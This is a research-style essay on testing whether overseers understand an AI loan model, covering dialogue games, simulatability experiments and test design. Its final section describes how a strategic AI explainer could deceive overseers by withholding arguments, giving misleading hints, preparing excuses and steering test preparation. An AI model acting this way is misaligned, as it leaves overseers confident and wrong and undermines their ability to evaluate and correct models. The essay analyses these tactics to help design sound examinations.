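"Should the bank keep the model?" is a poor question because both kinds of overseer say yes. In *Asking the Right Question*, Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2008) look for questions that reveal a person's reasons. The respondent can't evade the issue when asked a good question, and any defence she gives commits her to an underlying principle.

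Their example contains the same triangle inside a map of seven arguments, with KEEP as A5, UNFAIR as A6 and RECHECK as A7. The examiner asks, "How is A5 defended?" One answer is that A7 defeats A6. This commits the respondent to ranking *A* above *B*, since otherwise A5 would defeat A7 and she could not rely on A7. The other answer is that A6 does not defeat A5, which commits her to ranking *B* above *A*.

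At the bank, the question would be: "You want to keep the model. What is your answer to people who call it unfair?" The overseer puts fairness first if she says that officers will recheck the rejections, and cost first if she says that the model is unfair but the alternative costs too much.

This works because KEEP is acceptable under both rankings but cannot be defended without a ranking. If we ignore the values, every attack succeeds. KEEP then needs RECHECK to counter UNFAIR, but KEEP also attacks RECHECK, so it cannot rely on it. In the map of seven arguments, A2, A4 and A5 are all acceptable under both rankings. A respondent can defend A2 and A4 without mentioning values, so the examiner would learn nothing by challenging them, and only A5 is worth a question. The bank's equivalent of A2 might be the claim that the model approves 80% of applications, which anyone can defend by pointing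 to the log.

These questions reveal priorities, but an examiner can use the same idea to find out what an overseer thinks about the model. He needs a case where overseers with different ideas of the model all make the right prediction, but for different reasons. Suppose the unmentioned reason is a gap in the form, and an applicant has a low income, large debts and a gap. An overseer who believes that only income and debt matter predicts a rejection, and so does one who knows that gaps matter too. The examiner then asks, "Would the model still reject him if he earned twice as much and owed nothing?" The first overseer says no and the second says yes.

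The question "How do you defend that?" makes the overseer choose a ranking, but she can still choose one she doesn't actually hold, as she could in the earlier game.

### "But then"

Most of the dialogue games described so far use "why?" to ask the respondent for the reasons behind a claim. In *On the formalization Socratic dialogue*, Martin Caminada adds a move for asking about the claim's consequences. In his example, the respondent predicts a lasting tax cut. The opponent asks whether this will create a budget deficit, and the respondent agrees that it will. The opponent then asks whether Brussels will impose a fine for the deficit, and the respondent agrees again. But then there will be no money left for a lasting tax cut, so the respondent's answers contradict the prediction.

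For the loan model, the examiner could begin with the overseer's claim that only income and debt matter, and ask whether it follows that two applicants with the same income and debt always get the same result. If she agrees, he can show her an approved application with the same figures as application 4127 and ask whether the model must have approved 4127 as well. She has to either say yes, which contradicts the rejection recorded in the log, or withdraw an earlier claim.

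When the examiner asks "why?", the overseer has to supply the chain of reasoning, which should end at premises that both sides accept. When he says "but then", he supplies the chain himself, aiming for an absurd conclusion. He doesn't have to believe any of the steps. Caminada writes his commitment as C_O(C_P(*q*)), where O is the opponent (the examiner) and P is the proponent (the overseer), meaning that he is committed only to the claim that she is committed to *q*.

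The overseer can escape by arguing that a step has an exception. The man in Caminada's example could reply that France and Germany also have deficits, so nobody is likely to enforce the rule about fines. The bank's overseer could reply that two applicants with the same figures may get different results if the bank updated the model between their applications. The examiner would learn more from this reply than from the overseer's agreement, because the overseer has to know something about the model to think of it.

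Mackenzie's game DC can produce a similar exchange with its demand that a player resolve an inconsistency, but its "if *p* then *q*" allows no exceptions. DC also requires the person who states the rule to defend it, whereas "but then" leaves the other person to argue against it. Caminada considers the "but then" approach reasonable if both people are already bound by the rule, like two lawyers in the same jurisdiction. The bank's lending policy would qualify, but a rule about how the model works would not, so an examiner who relies on such a rule should have to produce evidence for it.

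In a "but then" test, the examiner does most of the reasoning, so an overseer who has understood nothing can say "yes, I suppose so" until she reaches a contradiction. The examiner could make this harder by mixing in consequences that don't follow from her claim. If she agrees that an applicant who changes his first name may get a different result, she has not been reasoning from her claim.

### A medieval game of consistency

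Logicians designed games of this kind long before Hamblin, who cited one of them, the *obligatio*, as an inspiration. Uckelman (2012), in *Medieval Disputationes de obligationibus as Formal Dialogue Systems*, reconstructs the version that Walter Burley described around 1302. An opponent puts forward a statement, the *positum*, which is often false. If the respondent admits it, he has to treat it as true until the opponent calls time. He must grant everything that follows from the positum and his earlier replies, and deny everything that conflicts with them. Any other statement is "irrelevant", and he grants it if it is true, denies it if it is false, and doubts it if he doesn't know.

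Suppose the bank's overseer plays as respondent and admits the false positum that the model approves every application. The examiner continues, "Either the model rejects some applications, or you wrote it yourself." Neither this statement nor its opposite follows from the positum, so she answers according to the facts. She grants the statement because the model does reject some applications. The examiner then says, "You wrote the model yourself." The positum rules out the first half of what she just granted, so she has to grant the second half. Uckelman shows that an opponent can use this method to make a respondent grant anything consistent with a false positum.

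The order of the statements matters too. If the examiner had begun with "You wrote the model yourself", the overseer would have denied it as false, and under the rules she would then have had to deny the either-or statement as well. She would have given opposite answers in the two games without breaking a rule in either.

Burley says the respondent must make any impossibility seem to follow from the positum, the statement he accepted at the start, and not from him. The respondent's aim is to stay consistent. Historians still disagree about why medieval scholars wanted to practise this. Their suggestions include academic exercise, reasoning about imaginary situations and the study of paradoxes.

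Every statement in the game has exactly one correct reply, so a bank's examiner can mark the answers without judging how convincing they are. The game also lets him test whether the overseer can reason about a possibility she doesn't believe in. He might ask, "Suppose that the model also rejects every form with a gap. An applicant has an excellent income, no debts and a gap in her form. Does the model approve her?" The right answer is no, but an overseer who can't set aside the income-and-debt explanation will say yes. If the examiner tries several suppositions, most of them false, he can include the real reason without revealing which one it is.

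A recent system, *Elenchus* (2026), borrows the roles of the obligatio, with an AI as the opponent and a person as the respondent. The person chooses which statements to commit to or deny, because the system is meant to examine what they believe and not only what they can maintain. The AI records commitments, denials and the tensions between them on a shared board, and probes whether the position is consistent and well grounded. This is closer to what a bank needs, since the overseer would be defending her own account of the model. But the AI would need evidence about the loan model, as well as her answers, to judge whether her account is well grounded.

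### Consistent and wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that an overseer's answers can be consistent and still be wrong. The bank's overseer reasons well from the income-and-debt explanation, and none of her answers contradicts another. Without application 4127, the examiner could keep saying "but then" and never reach a contradiction.

Learning something true can even make an overseer less consistent. When she first reads the file on application 4127, she may accept that the model rejected it and still maintain that only income and debt matter. Her beliefs now conflict, although she knows more about the model than before. The experienced overseer has a similar problem if he correctly predicts some of the odd rejections but repeats the official explanation when he describes the model. An examiner who marked only for consistency would rank him below a colleague who had never noticed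 anything unusual.

One advantage of consistency is that an examiner can test it without knowing the truth. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. As Krabbe and van Laar interpret him, Aristotle described discussions in which a layman exposes a false expert by drawing premises from him and using them to refute him. But the layman cannot use this method to confirm that someone is an expert, because a person who never contradicts himself may have the facts right or may have a coherent fantasy. Krabbe and van Laar also mention that a skilful questioner can abuse the method to refute a real expert, so a contradiction may show only that the overseer is less practised in debate than the examiner.

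Medieval authors generally judged the respondent by whether he had avoided contradiction. Uckelman distinguishes this from a stricter standard, which requires every reply to follow the rules. A respondent who grants an irrelevant falsehood may remain consistent but still fail the stricter standard, because the rules require him to answer irrelevant statements according to the facts. Marking every reply therefore requires some facts from outside the dialogue, even in a game about consistency.

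The best reply to the objection is to accept it and also check the overseer's answers against the model's behaviour. The bank could put its decision log into the context, the part of a dialogue game that no player may dispute. Her position would then have to be consistent with what the model did as well as with itself.

The forcing questions help the examiner use this key. When the overseer agreed to the examiner's first "but then", she committed herself to the claim that two applicants with the same income and debt always get the same result. That claim is precise enough to check against a log, unlike "The model weighs income and debt". If the examiner checked decisions at random, he would need about 1,500 of them for a 95% chance of including an odd rejection. With the precise claim, he can instead have a computer search the log for pairs of applicants with equal figures and different results.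 If nobody else has the same figures as the applicant in 4127, he can fill the gap in a copy of that applicant's form, run it through the model and see whether the result changes.

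## What do experiments show about testing understanding of AI systems?

An examiner who has the model's recorded decisions can show the overseer an application she has never seen and ask what the model decided. This is called a simulation question because she has to simulate the model in her head. In the simplest form, forward prediction, she sees only the application. In the other common form, she also sees the model's decision, and the examiner asks whether it would change if something about the applicant were different.

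Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed judging explanations by such questions in 2017. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had people predict a model's answers before and after seeing explanations, to separate what the explanations taught them from what they would have guessed anyway. They did not find clear evidence that every kind of explanation helped. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the changed-question form to language models and called it counterfactual simulatability.

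The answers don't have to be yes or no. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that summarises news and explains that a summary should include the key event. Someone who then sees an article about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics can predict that the summary will mention the ceremony, though not how it will be worded.

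### Do explanations improve predictions?

Several experiments from 2026 had AI models make the predictions instead of people, which allows much larger samples. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 language models short profiles and a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a man in his forties with chest pain and normal cholesterol has heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. A second AI saw the profile and the answer, then predicted the first model's answer for another real profile that differed in at most two features. It predicted once without the explanation and once with it. Five AIs made these predictions, on 7,000 pairs of profiles.

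A predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues measure the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. They call this the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means that every prediction made with the explanation was right, 0 means that the explanation did not change accuracy, and a negative value means that it lowered accuracy. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best of them removed about a third of the errors.

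The loan model's explanation would score far higher. Someone who always guesses "approved" is right 80% of the time, and the explanation raises that to 99.8%. Its NSG is therefore 0.198 ÷ 0.2, or 99%, even though it leaves out the reason for the odd rejections. Mayne and colleagues warn that NSG measures the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving it into four women. It let the car drive on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so even an overseer who understood the explanation perfectly would have predicted the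 wrong choice.

What the test reveals depends on the choice of the second case. If the examiner changes only one feature at a time, he won't find out whether the overseer knows how features combine. If he changes features at random, he may invent patients who could not exist. If the new case is too different from the first, it tests knowledge that the first case doesn't provide. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Asking people to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill mostly tests whether they know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

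*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. The models' ordinary explanations did not help AI predictors. After training to explain themselves better, the models confidently named specific changes that they said would alter their behaviour, but they were often wrong. These new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. Application 4127 is also a case of unusual behaviour, so this experiment is probably closer to the overseer's problem than one about typical patients.

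### More confident, barely more accurate

The results for people are weaker. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict the answers of a "robot", which was GPT-4. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", the robot's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasons. In a second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation.

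With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Accuracy rose most, by 6 percentage points, on follow-ups that added context to the original question. On follow-ups that changed an assumption, such as what would happen if France had a president instead of a king, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from a coin flip.

The written reasons help explain this. People predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up question well when the explanation stated a criterion that the answer also depended on, and badly when it contained a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the robot would judge police officers to be in danger. Such details led some people to abandon a correct prediction.

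Hong and Roth also gave the task to AI judges. The weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. On questions that people also answered, an AI judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. I am therefore wary of assuming that an explanation that helps an AI predictor will help a human overseer as much. The human sample was small, though, and covered only one model's explanations.

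This gap between confidence and accuracy is a problem for studies that only ask people how well they understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26. The higher ratings may reflect better understanding, but a study that only collected ratings would have recorded a larger rise among Hong and Roth's volunteers, whose predictions barely improved. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar finding by Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt they understood a model after reading its explanations but predicted its decisions on new cases poorly.

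### Do people learn more by asking questions?

The volunteers in these studies could not ask the system anything. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tested whether people learn more about a model when they can ask questions. They recruited 200 people online and showed them a model that uses census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

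The experiment had three phases. Participants first used only their intuition to predict the incomes of ten people, half of whom had high incomes and half low. In the learning phase, they worked through ten more profiles. For each, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and its explanations, and then predicted the result for a slightly altered version of the profile with the changes highlighted. Finally, they predicted what the model would predict for the original ten people, without any help.

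The two groups differed only in the learning phase. One group received a static report with all the explanations. The other had a chat window and a menu of questions, and saw the answers to whichever questions they clicked. They could ask:

- which attributes mattered most to the prediction;
- which mattered least;
- how strongly each attribute counted;
- what would have to be different for the prediction to switch;
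- how much could change without switching it;
- what would happen if one particular attribute changed and the others stayed the same;
- how the values of an attribute, such as age, were distributed in the data.

After excluding people who had not finished or had not paid attention, Mindlin and colleagues analysed 54 readers and 53 questioners. The groups started out level, but the questioners did better in the final test (p = 0.004). The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model or in how confident they were, so these ratings alone would have suggested that asking questions made no difference.

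The highest scorers asked more questions than the lowest scorers, and asked more about individual attributes. They typically first asked which attributes mattered most, then what would happen if one of them changed. The lowest scorers more often went straight to the second question and stopped sooner. Across all questioners, asking about individual attributes had a correlation of 0.51 with understanding. Yet both the highest and the lowest scorers rated the question about changing one attribute as the least useful.

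This somewhat supports the idea that an examiner can learn about an overseer from the questions she asks. It doesn't establish that asking the questions produced the understanding, since people who already understand more may also know better what to ask. An examiner would see less of an overseer's skill at asking questions if the overseer chose from a menu of questions written by someone else.

The study also excluded almost half of the people it recruited. One check used a decoy attribute, "work-life balance", which had no effect on the model and which the explanations always listed as least important. Mindlin and colleagues excluded anyone who cited it as a reason in the final test. Some of those people were presumably not paying attention, but others may have tried and misunderstood. If so, excluding them made people's understanding look better than it was. A bank could use a similar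 decoy, but it should count anyone who cites it as having failed the test.

The researchers had first tried the experiment on 80 computer science students, using medical records. The students looked up unfamiliar terms or guessed, and had trouble remembering numerical thresholds that varied from patient to patient. They also struggled to apply what they had learned to very different test cases. The main study therefore used familiar attributes, mostly categories instead of numbers, and test cases close to the teaching cases. The bank's overseer might well do worse than the questioners did, because she has to reason about income and debt, which are numbers, and about whoever applies next.

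### Learning to program with an AI assistant

An overseer can also lose the chance to understand something by letting an AI do the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, and half had access to an AI assistant that could write both in full. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

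The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average and were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code and narrowest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The group without AI also reported learning more, so self-reported and measured understanding agreed in this study.

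How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one. Four programmers who had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others did the same but then asked it questions until they understood the code, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the people who chose to ask questions may have been more diligent. Still, both groups handed in code that the AI had written, and only the quiz showed the difference in their understanding.

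The quiz took several attempts to get right. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings reduced this only to about 25%. In a later pilot, screen recordings showed people scrolling between questions and working out an answer from the code in another question. Shen and Tamkin then split the quiz into pages so that no question gave away the answer to another on the same page. A bank could easily let one question give away the answers to others, since a question about gaps in the form would alert the overseer to gaps in every later question.

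The quiz tested knowledge of a programming library rather than of the AI assistant, so the study is only indirect evidence about understanding an AI system.

### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could teach experts something that people did not already know. AlphaZero is a chess program that taught itself to play better than any human. The researchers searched its internal calculations for patterns that guided its plans, which they call concepts. They kept the concepts that another program could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games.

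Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept, so they had no explanation to memorise.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
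| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. A chess position usually has dozens of legal moves, so a correct answer is much stronger evidence than it would be on a yes-or-no question.

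The study had no comparison group, however, and each grandmaster saw only about four positions per concept in each test. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The new positions may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. The researchers could have tested the second possibility by including some positions where the obvious move was best.

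The scoring also counted only whether a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. The players' comments in an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), show differences in understanding that this scoring missed. One player got full credit for finding the right move without seeing some of the finer points of the plan behind it. In another position, a player mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a different one and got no credit.

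In one position from the 2025 paper, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black attacks it with a pawn, then retreated to e3. This seemingly wasteful detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the protection around Black's king. White can then sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. Someone could learn to play the bishop to g5 without knowing any of this. To test whether they understand the move, an examiner would have to ask why White doesn't go straight to e3.

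### Marking a 20-question test

Suppose the bank shows its overseer 20 applications, asks whether the model approved each one, and sets the pass mark at 15. Twenty coin flips can come out in 1,048,576 equally likely ways, and 21,700 of these give at least 15 right answers. An overseer who guesses by flipping a coin passes about 2% of the time, or about 6% if the bank allows three attempts with fresh questions.

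Someone who always answers "approved" does much better. If the bank draws the 20 applications at random, each answer has an 80% chance of being right, and by coincidence the chance of passing is also about 80%. If the bank matches the test to the approval rate, with 16 approvals and four rejections, the same person scores 16 and passes every time. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar problem in studies of trust. When an AI is nearly always right, people who believe everything it says are usually right too, whether or not they evaluate its answers.

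The bank should therefore use ten approvals and ten rejections. An overseer who always answers "approved" then scores 10 points and fails. But one who recognises all ten approvals and only half of the rejections scores 15 and passes. A separate pass mark for rejections, say eight out of ten, would prevent this.

Guessing also helps people who know part of the subject. Someone who knows ten of the answers and flips a coin for the rest passes 62% of the time. Raising the pass mark to 18 cuts this to about 5%, but also fails about a third of overseers who are right 90% of the time. A longer test is better. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 34, someone who knows half the answers passes about 6% of the time, while an overseer who is right 90% of the time passes about 90% of the time.

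When asked about a changed application, a person can follow a rule much like "always approve" by always answering that the model's prediction stays the same. Some of Hong and Roth's volunteers used this rule, and it worked well when the follow-up hardly differed from the original question. Mindlin and colleagues avoided rewarding it by balancing changes that switched the model's prediction against changes that did not.

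Common sense is harder to control for. Anyone can guess, without seeing an explanation, that a bank's model is more likely to reject people with large debts. The bank could measure the effect of such guesses by testing the overseer before and after she reads the explanation, using different applications each time. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same comparison with AI predictors. The difference between the overseer's two scores shows what the explanation added, but the second score matters more than the source of her knowledge when deciding whether she is fit to oversee the model.

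### What each kind of question misses

An overseer could pass a well-balanced test of this kind without knowing why the model makes the decisions it does. Different kinds of questions reveal different gaps in understanding.

| Question | Example for the loan model | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | Does the model approve this applicant? | She can only repeat the explanation, not apply it. | She may predict correctly from habit or common sense. |
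| Changed feature | The model rejected him. Would it still do so if he paid off his car loan? | She doesn't know which facts matter. | One change at a time won't show whether she knows how facts combine. |
| Boundary case | These two applicants differ by 500 in income. Does the model treat them differently? | She knows that income helps but not how much. | She may have memorised a threshold, or may understand the model and forget the number. |
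| Expected failure | For what kind of applicant would the explanation give the wrong result? | She assumes that the explanation is complete. | "Unusual ones" sounds wise and commits her to nothing. |
| Reason why not | Why did the model reject her and not him, when he owes more? | She predicts correctly for the wrong reason. | A fluent speaker can invent a plausible reason. |

The first two kinds have the most evidence because they are the easiest to mark. Asking about a changed feature separates recall from understanding more reliably than asking about a new input, particularly if the examiner makes the changes and only some of them affect the result.

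Questions about boundary cases can test memory instead of understanding. Students in Mindlin and colleagues' pilot struggled to remember thresholds, but an overseer who could see the thresholds might reason about them well. The bank could let her look them up, then test whether she uses them correctly.

The question about expected failures matters most for the bank's overseer. The closest evidence comes from Shen and Tamkin's questions about finding errors in code, which showed the widest gap between their two groups. But a programmer looking for an error has the code in front of her, while an overseer who has seen only the explanation may only be able to say that she doesn't know where the model fails. If she does name a type of applicant, the examiner can test her answer by running a few such applicants through the model.

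A reason is harder to check than a prediction, because the log records decisions but not the reasons for them. The examiner can test the overseer's reason by turning it into further predictions. If she says debt caused a rejection, he can lower the debt in a copy of the application and run it again. For application 4127, this would show that debt was not the reason, even if her explanation had sounded convincing.

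### Has anyone tested an examination dialogue?

No study seems to have given overseers of an AI system an examination based on argumentation theory and checked whether the results matched their understanding of the system. Mindlin and colleagues come closest to testing a dialogue, but their participants questioned the system and then took an ordinary prediction test. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) combines a formal model of explanatory dialogue with a workshop in which orthopaedic surgeons tried out explanations in the form of arguments. The surgeons found the explanations informative and could interpret them correctly. The workshop tested only the explanations, and Berman leaves evaluating the dialogue model to future work.

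Everyday conversation offers little evidence either, because people rarely test each other. Alshomary, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations*, collected 399 dialogues from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Only 17 of the 3,457 turns (about 0.5%) tested whether the other person had understood, compared with 3.6% in a collection of dialogues with expert explainers. Those 17 turns appeared mostly in dialogues that went badly, and Alshomary and colleagues suggest that explainers may start testing only once an explanation has failed. Annotators rated each dialogue's success by reading it, so the ratings don't show how many of the people who seemed satisfied had understood.

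An experiment on examination dialogues could start from Mindlin and colleagues' design. After the learning phase, an examiner would question each participant with "how do you defend that?" and "but then", and estimate how well the participant understood the model. The participants would then predict the model's decisions on a large set of new cases, including some that the explanations handled badly. If the examiner's estimates predicted their accuracy better than a short written test did, the dialogue would be worth the extra time.

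## How can a strategic explainer leave an overseer confident and wrong?

To test an overseer on cases that the explanation handles badly, an examiner has to find some, and the explainer may have the best information about where they are. An explainer that aimed to help the overseer understand the model would point them out. A strategic explainer chooses what to say for its effect on the overseer's verdict, so it leaves these cases out if mentioning them would make her less likely to approve the model. If training rewards an explainer whenever an overseer approves, the explainer may learn to give whatever explanations get approval, even without malice or a plan.

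Most dialogue models take a more helpful explainer for granted.

| Model | Assumption | What a strategic explainer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Walton's explanation dialogue | The explainer tries to pass on understanding. | It can stop as soon as the overseer feels satisfied. |
| Black and Hunter's inquiry | Each agent asserts every relevant argument it can build. | It can assert only the arguments that favour approval. |
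| Arioua and Croitoru's explanation system | The explainer admits when it has no explanation. | It can offer one that merely sounds plausible. |
| Prakken's persuasion game | Players make every argument that their statements allow; otherwise the result may not reflect the evidence. | It can keep back arguments that would hurt its case. |

In each case, a referee would see only legal moves.

### When the teacher also sets the test

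Suppose the bank relies on the explainer for everything. The problem then builds up in four steps:

1. The overseer learns about the model from the explainer, so apart from some common sense about lending, she believes what it told her.
2. The examiner needs questions. The explainer knows the model best, so he asks it to write some, or bases his own on its explanation.
3. He also needs an answer key, and he takes that from the explanation too.
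4. The overseer's answers match the key. She has clearly learned what the explainer taught her, but her answers would match just as well if the explanation were false.

If the explainer had falsely said that the model weighs income against age, a diligent overseer would learn this and score 20 out of 20 on the test, while a careless one might score 12. The scores would correctly show who had studied harder, but the overseer with the higher score would also be more misinformed about the model.

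An overseer who understood the system better would lose marks. If she had read the file on application 4127 and suspected that gaps in the form matter, she would predict a rejection for an applicant with good figures and a gap. The examiner would mark her wrong because the answer key lists "approved".

Much of the problem remains if the examiner replaces only the questions or only the answer key. If he draws real files but marks the answers against the explanation, he may draw application 4127, but he will mark the overseer's wrong prediction as right. If he marks against the decision log but lets the explainer pick the files, the explainer can leave out application 4127.

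### Leaving out one true argument

An explainer can mislead the overseer without saying anything false, by hiding arguments. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, distinguish making up arguments from hiding them. They assume an outside verifier catches anyone who makes one up, much as a court punishes perjury, but they call hiding one "almost impossible to detect in practice".

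Their approach comes from mechanism design, a branch of economics that researchers use to find rules under which self-interested people do best by being honest. All participants present their arguments at once, and a judge decides which ones stand. As in Prakken's game, an argument stands if every attack on it fails.

In a later paper, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, give each participant one main claim that it wants the judge to accept. Their example has three participants and a chain of four arguments, each attacking the next. They use only symbols, but the chain fits the loan model:

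- RULE, which the explainer knows: the log entry for application 4127 is correct, because the model rejects forms with gaps.
- ERROR, from the bank's records manager: application 4127 is no reason to wait, because the entry is probably a clerical error.
- ODD, from the examiner: the bank should not approve the model yet, because it rejected application 4127 despite good figures.
- APPROVE, the explainer's main claim: the bank should approve the model, because it weighs income against debt.

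If the explainer reveals both of its arguments, RULE stands and defeats ERROR. Nothing else attacks ODD, so ODD stands and defeats APPROVE. If the explainer withholds RULE, ERROR stands and defeats ODD, so APPROVE stands. The explainer gets its preferred verdict by not correcting the records manager's honest mistake.

Rahwan and colleagues prove that every participant does best by revealing everything if nobody holds an argument that defeats their own main claim, either directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks. The loan case fails this condition because three attacks lead from RULE to APPROVE. In the 2008 paper, participants want the judge to accept as many of their arguments as possible, and honesty is always best if and only if no participant's own arguments defeat one another, directly or indirectly.

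The condition in the later paper is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the explainer can also argue that application 4127 is no reason to wait because the bank's own policy requires complete forms. This argument defeats ODD whether or not anyone mentions RULE, so the explainer loses nothing by revealing RULE. An explainer can therefore be open about a reason it can defend, but it has much more to lose by revealing that the model uses a stand-in for ethnicity, which is what the overseer most needs to know.

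If participants can also make up arguments, Rahwan and colleagues add a second condition, that no argument a participant lacks may defend its main claim. This is very demanding, and the loan case fails it because the explainer could invent ERROR. The bank would also struggle to check either condition, because it would have to know which arguments the explainer holds, which is what it is trying to find out.

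### Lies, hints and excuses

*Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2012) studies debates in which a player may use false or inaccurate arguments to win. *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama, 2013) gives the example of a trial. The defence argues that an eyewitness is unreliable because it was dark. The prosecutor has no honest reply, so he says that the witness saw the suspect by the light of the victim's apartment, although he knows the light was broken.

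Sakama sorts claims by how they relate to what the speaker believes:

| Claim | What the speaker believes |
|---|---|
| Credible | The conclusion is true, for the reason given. |
| Misleading | The conclusion is true, but not for the reason given. |
| Incredible | The conclusion may be true, but the speaker's beliefs don't settle it. |
| Incorrect | The speaker doesn't believe the conclusion, but it doesn't contradict the speaker's beliefs. |
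| False | The conclusion contradicts the speaker's beliefs. |

Sakama recommends that a player who runs out of credible claims try an incredible one, then an incorrect one, and a false one only as a last resort. Sakama considers misleading claims useless for winning, because the player could reach the same conclusion honestly. In an explanation, though, the reason matters as much as the conclusion. The misleading claim "The model rejected application 4127 because of the applicant's debts" has a true conclusion but a false reason, and it could stop an overseer from looking any further.

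Sakama also proves that an honest player wins if it knows everything its opponent knows and more, so a better-informed player has no need to cheat. The explainer usually knows far more about the model than the overseer does, but it may still need to cheat, because an honest player can only make claims it believes. If the explainer wants her to accept that only income and debt matter, its extra knowledge doesn't give it an honest way to win. Sakama's definition of honesty also covers only what a player claims, so an explainer that correctly explains a hundred ordinary rejections and never mentions gaps would count as honest.

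Takahashi and Yokohama focus on this kind of omission in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*. In their example, Alice wants Bob to apply to Professor Charlie's laboratory. She tells him that Charlie is generous but doesn't mention that he is strict, which she knows would put Bob off. Bob can accuse her of hiding this only if he knows that Charlie is strict and can predict that Alice knows it too.

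In their model, the listener can voice such a suspicion, and the speaker must immediately give an excuse. Takahashi and Yokohama prove that a speaker whose argument was honest always has an honest excuse. A dishonest speaker may also have an excuse, and if he has enough of them, the listener never discovers the deception. The overseer is in a weaker position than a well-informed Bob, because a listener in the model can suspect a speaker only of hiding something the listener already knows, and the overseer has never heard of the rule about gaps.

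A speaker can also suggest something false without committing to it. In testimony that Venant and colleagues discuss, a prosecutor asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one for about six months. The answer suggested that he had never had a personal account, but he didn't say so, and the prosecutor didn't ask again. Similarly, if the overseer asks whether the model uses anything besides income and debt, the explainer could reply that those two account for 99% of rejections. This is true, but she might well take it to mean that the model uses nothing else.

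Venant and colleagues model the effect of such hints by imagining a jury that discounts a speaker's good points by the probability that the speaker is dishonest. The jury begins by trusting everyone, and its trust falls only when an opponent successfully attacks something the speaker said or implied, so a hint that nobody challenges does not reduce it. (Taken literally, the model starts the probability of dishonesty at zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it from there, so the jury needs a little initial doubt.) An overseer who knows only the explanation has no grounds for a challenge, so her trust in the explainer would stay intact.

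### Preparing answers and steering questions

An explainer that can predict the examiner's questions can prepare the overseer for them without her realising it. Someone who memorises a table of 900 results knows she is memorising, but an overseer whose explainer takes her through the usual questions may think she is learning about the model. She may be right, since the examples could be accurate and useful, but her score would still overstate how well she could handle questions she hadn't been prepared for.

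The explainer can also prepare the overseer for awkward evidence. If it has told her that the log contains a few clerical errors, she can call application 4127 one of them when the examiner shows it to her, and she will sound like someone who knows the system well. Her answers will be consistent, like those of an overseer who defends a ranking of values that isn't her own, so the examiner can't detect the preparation from the answers alone.

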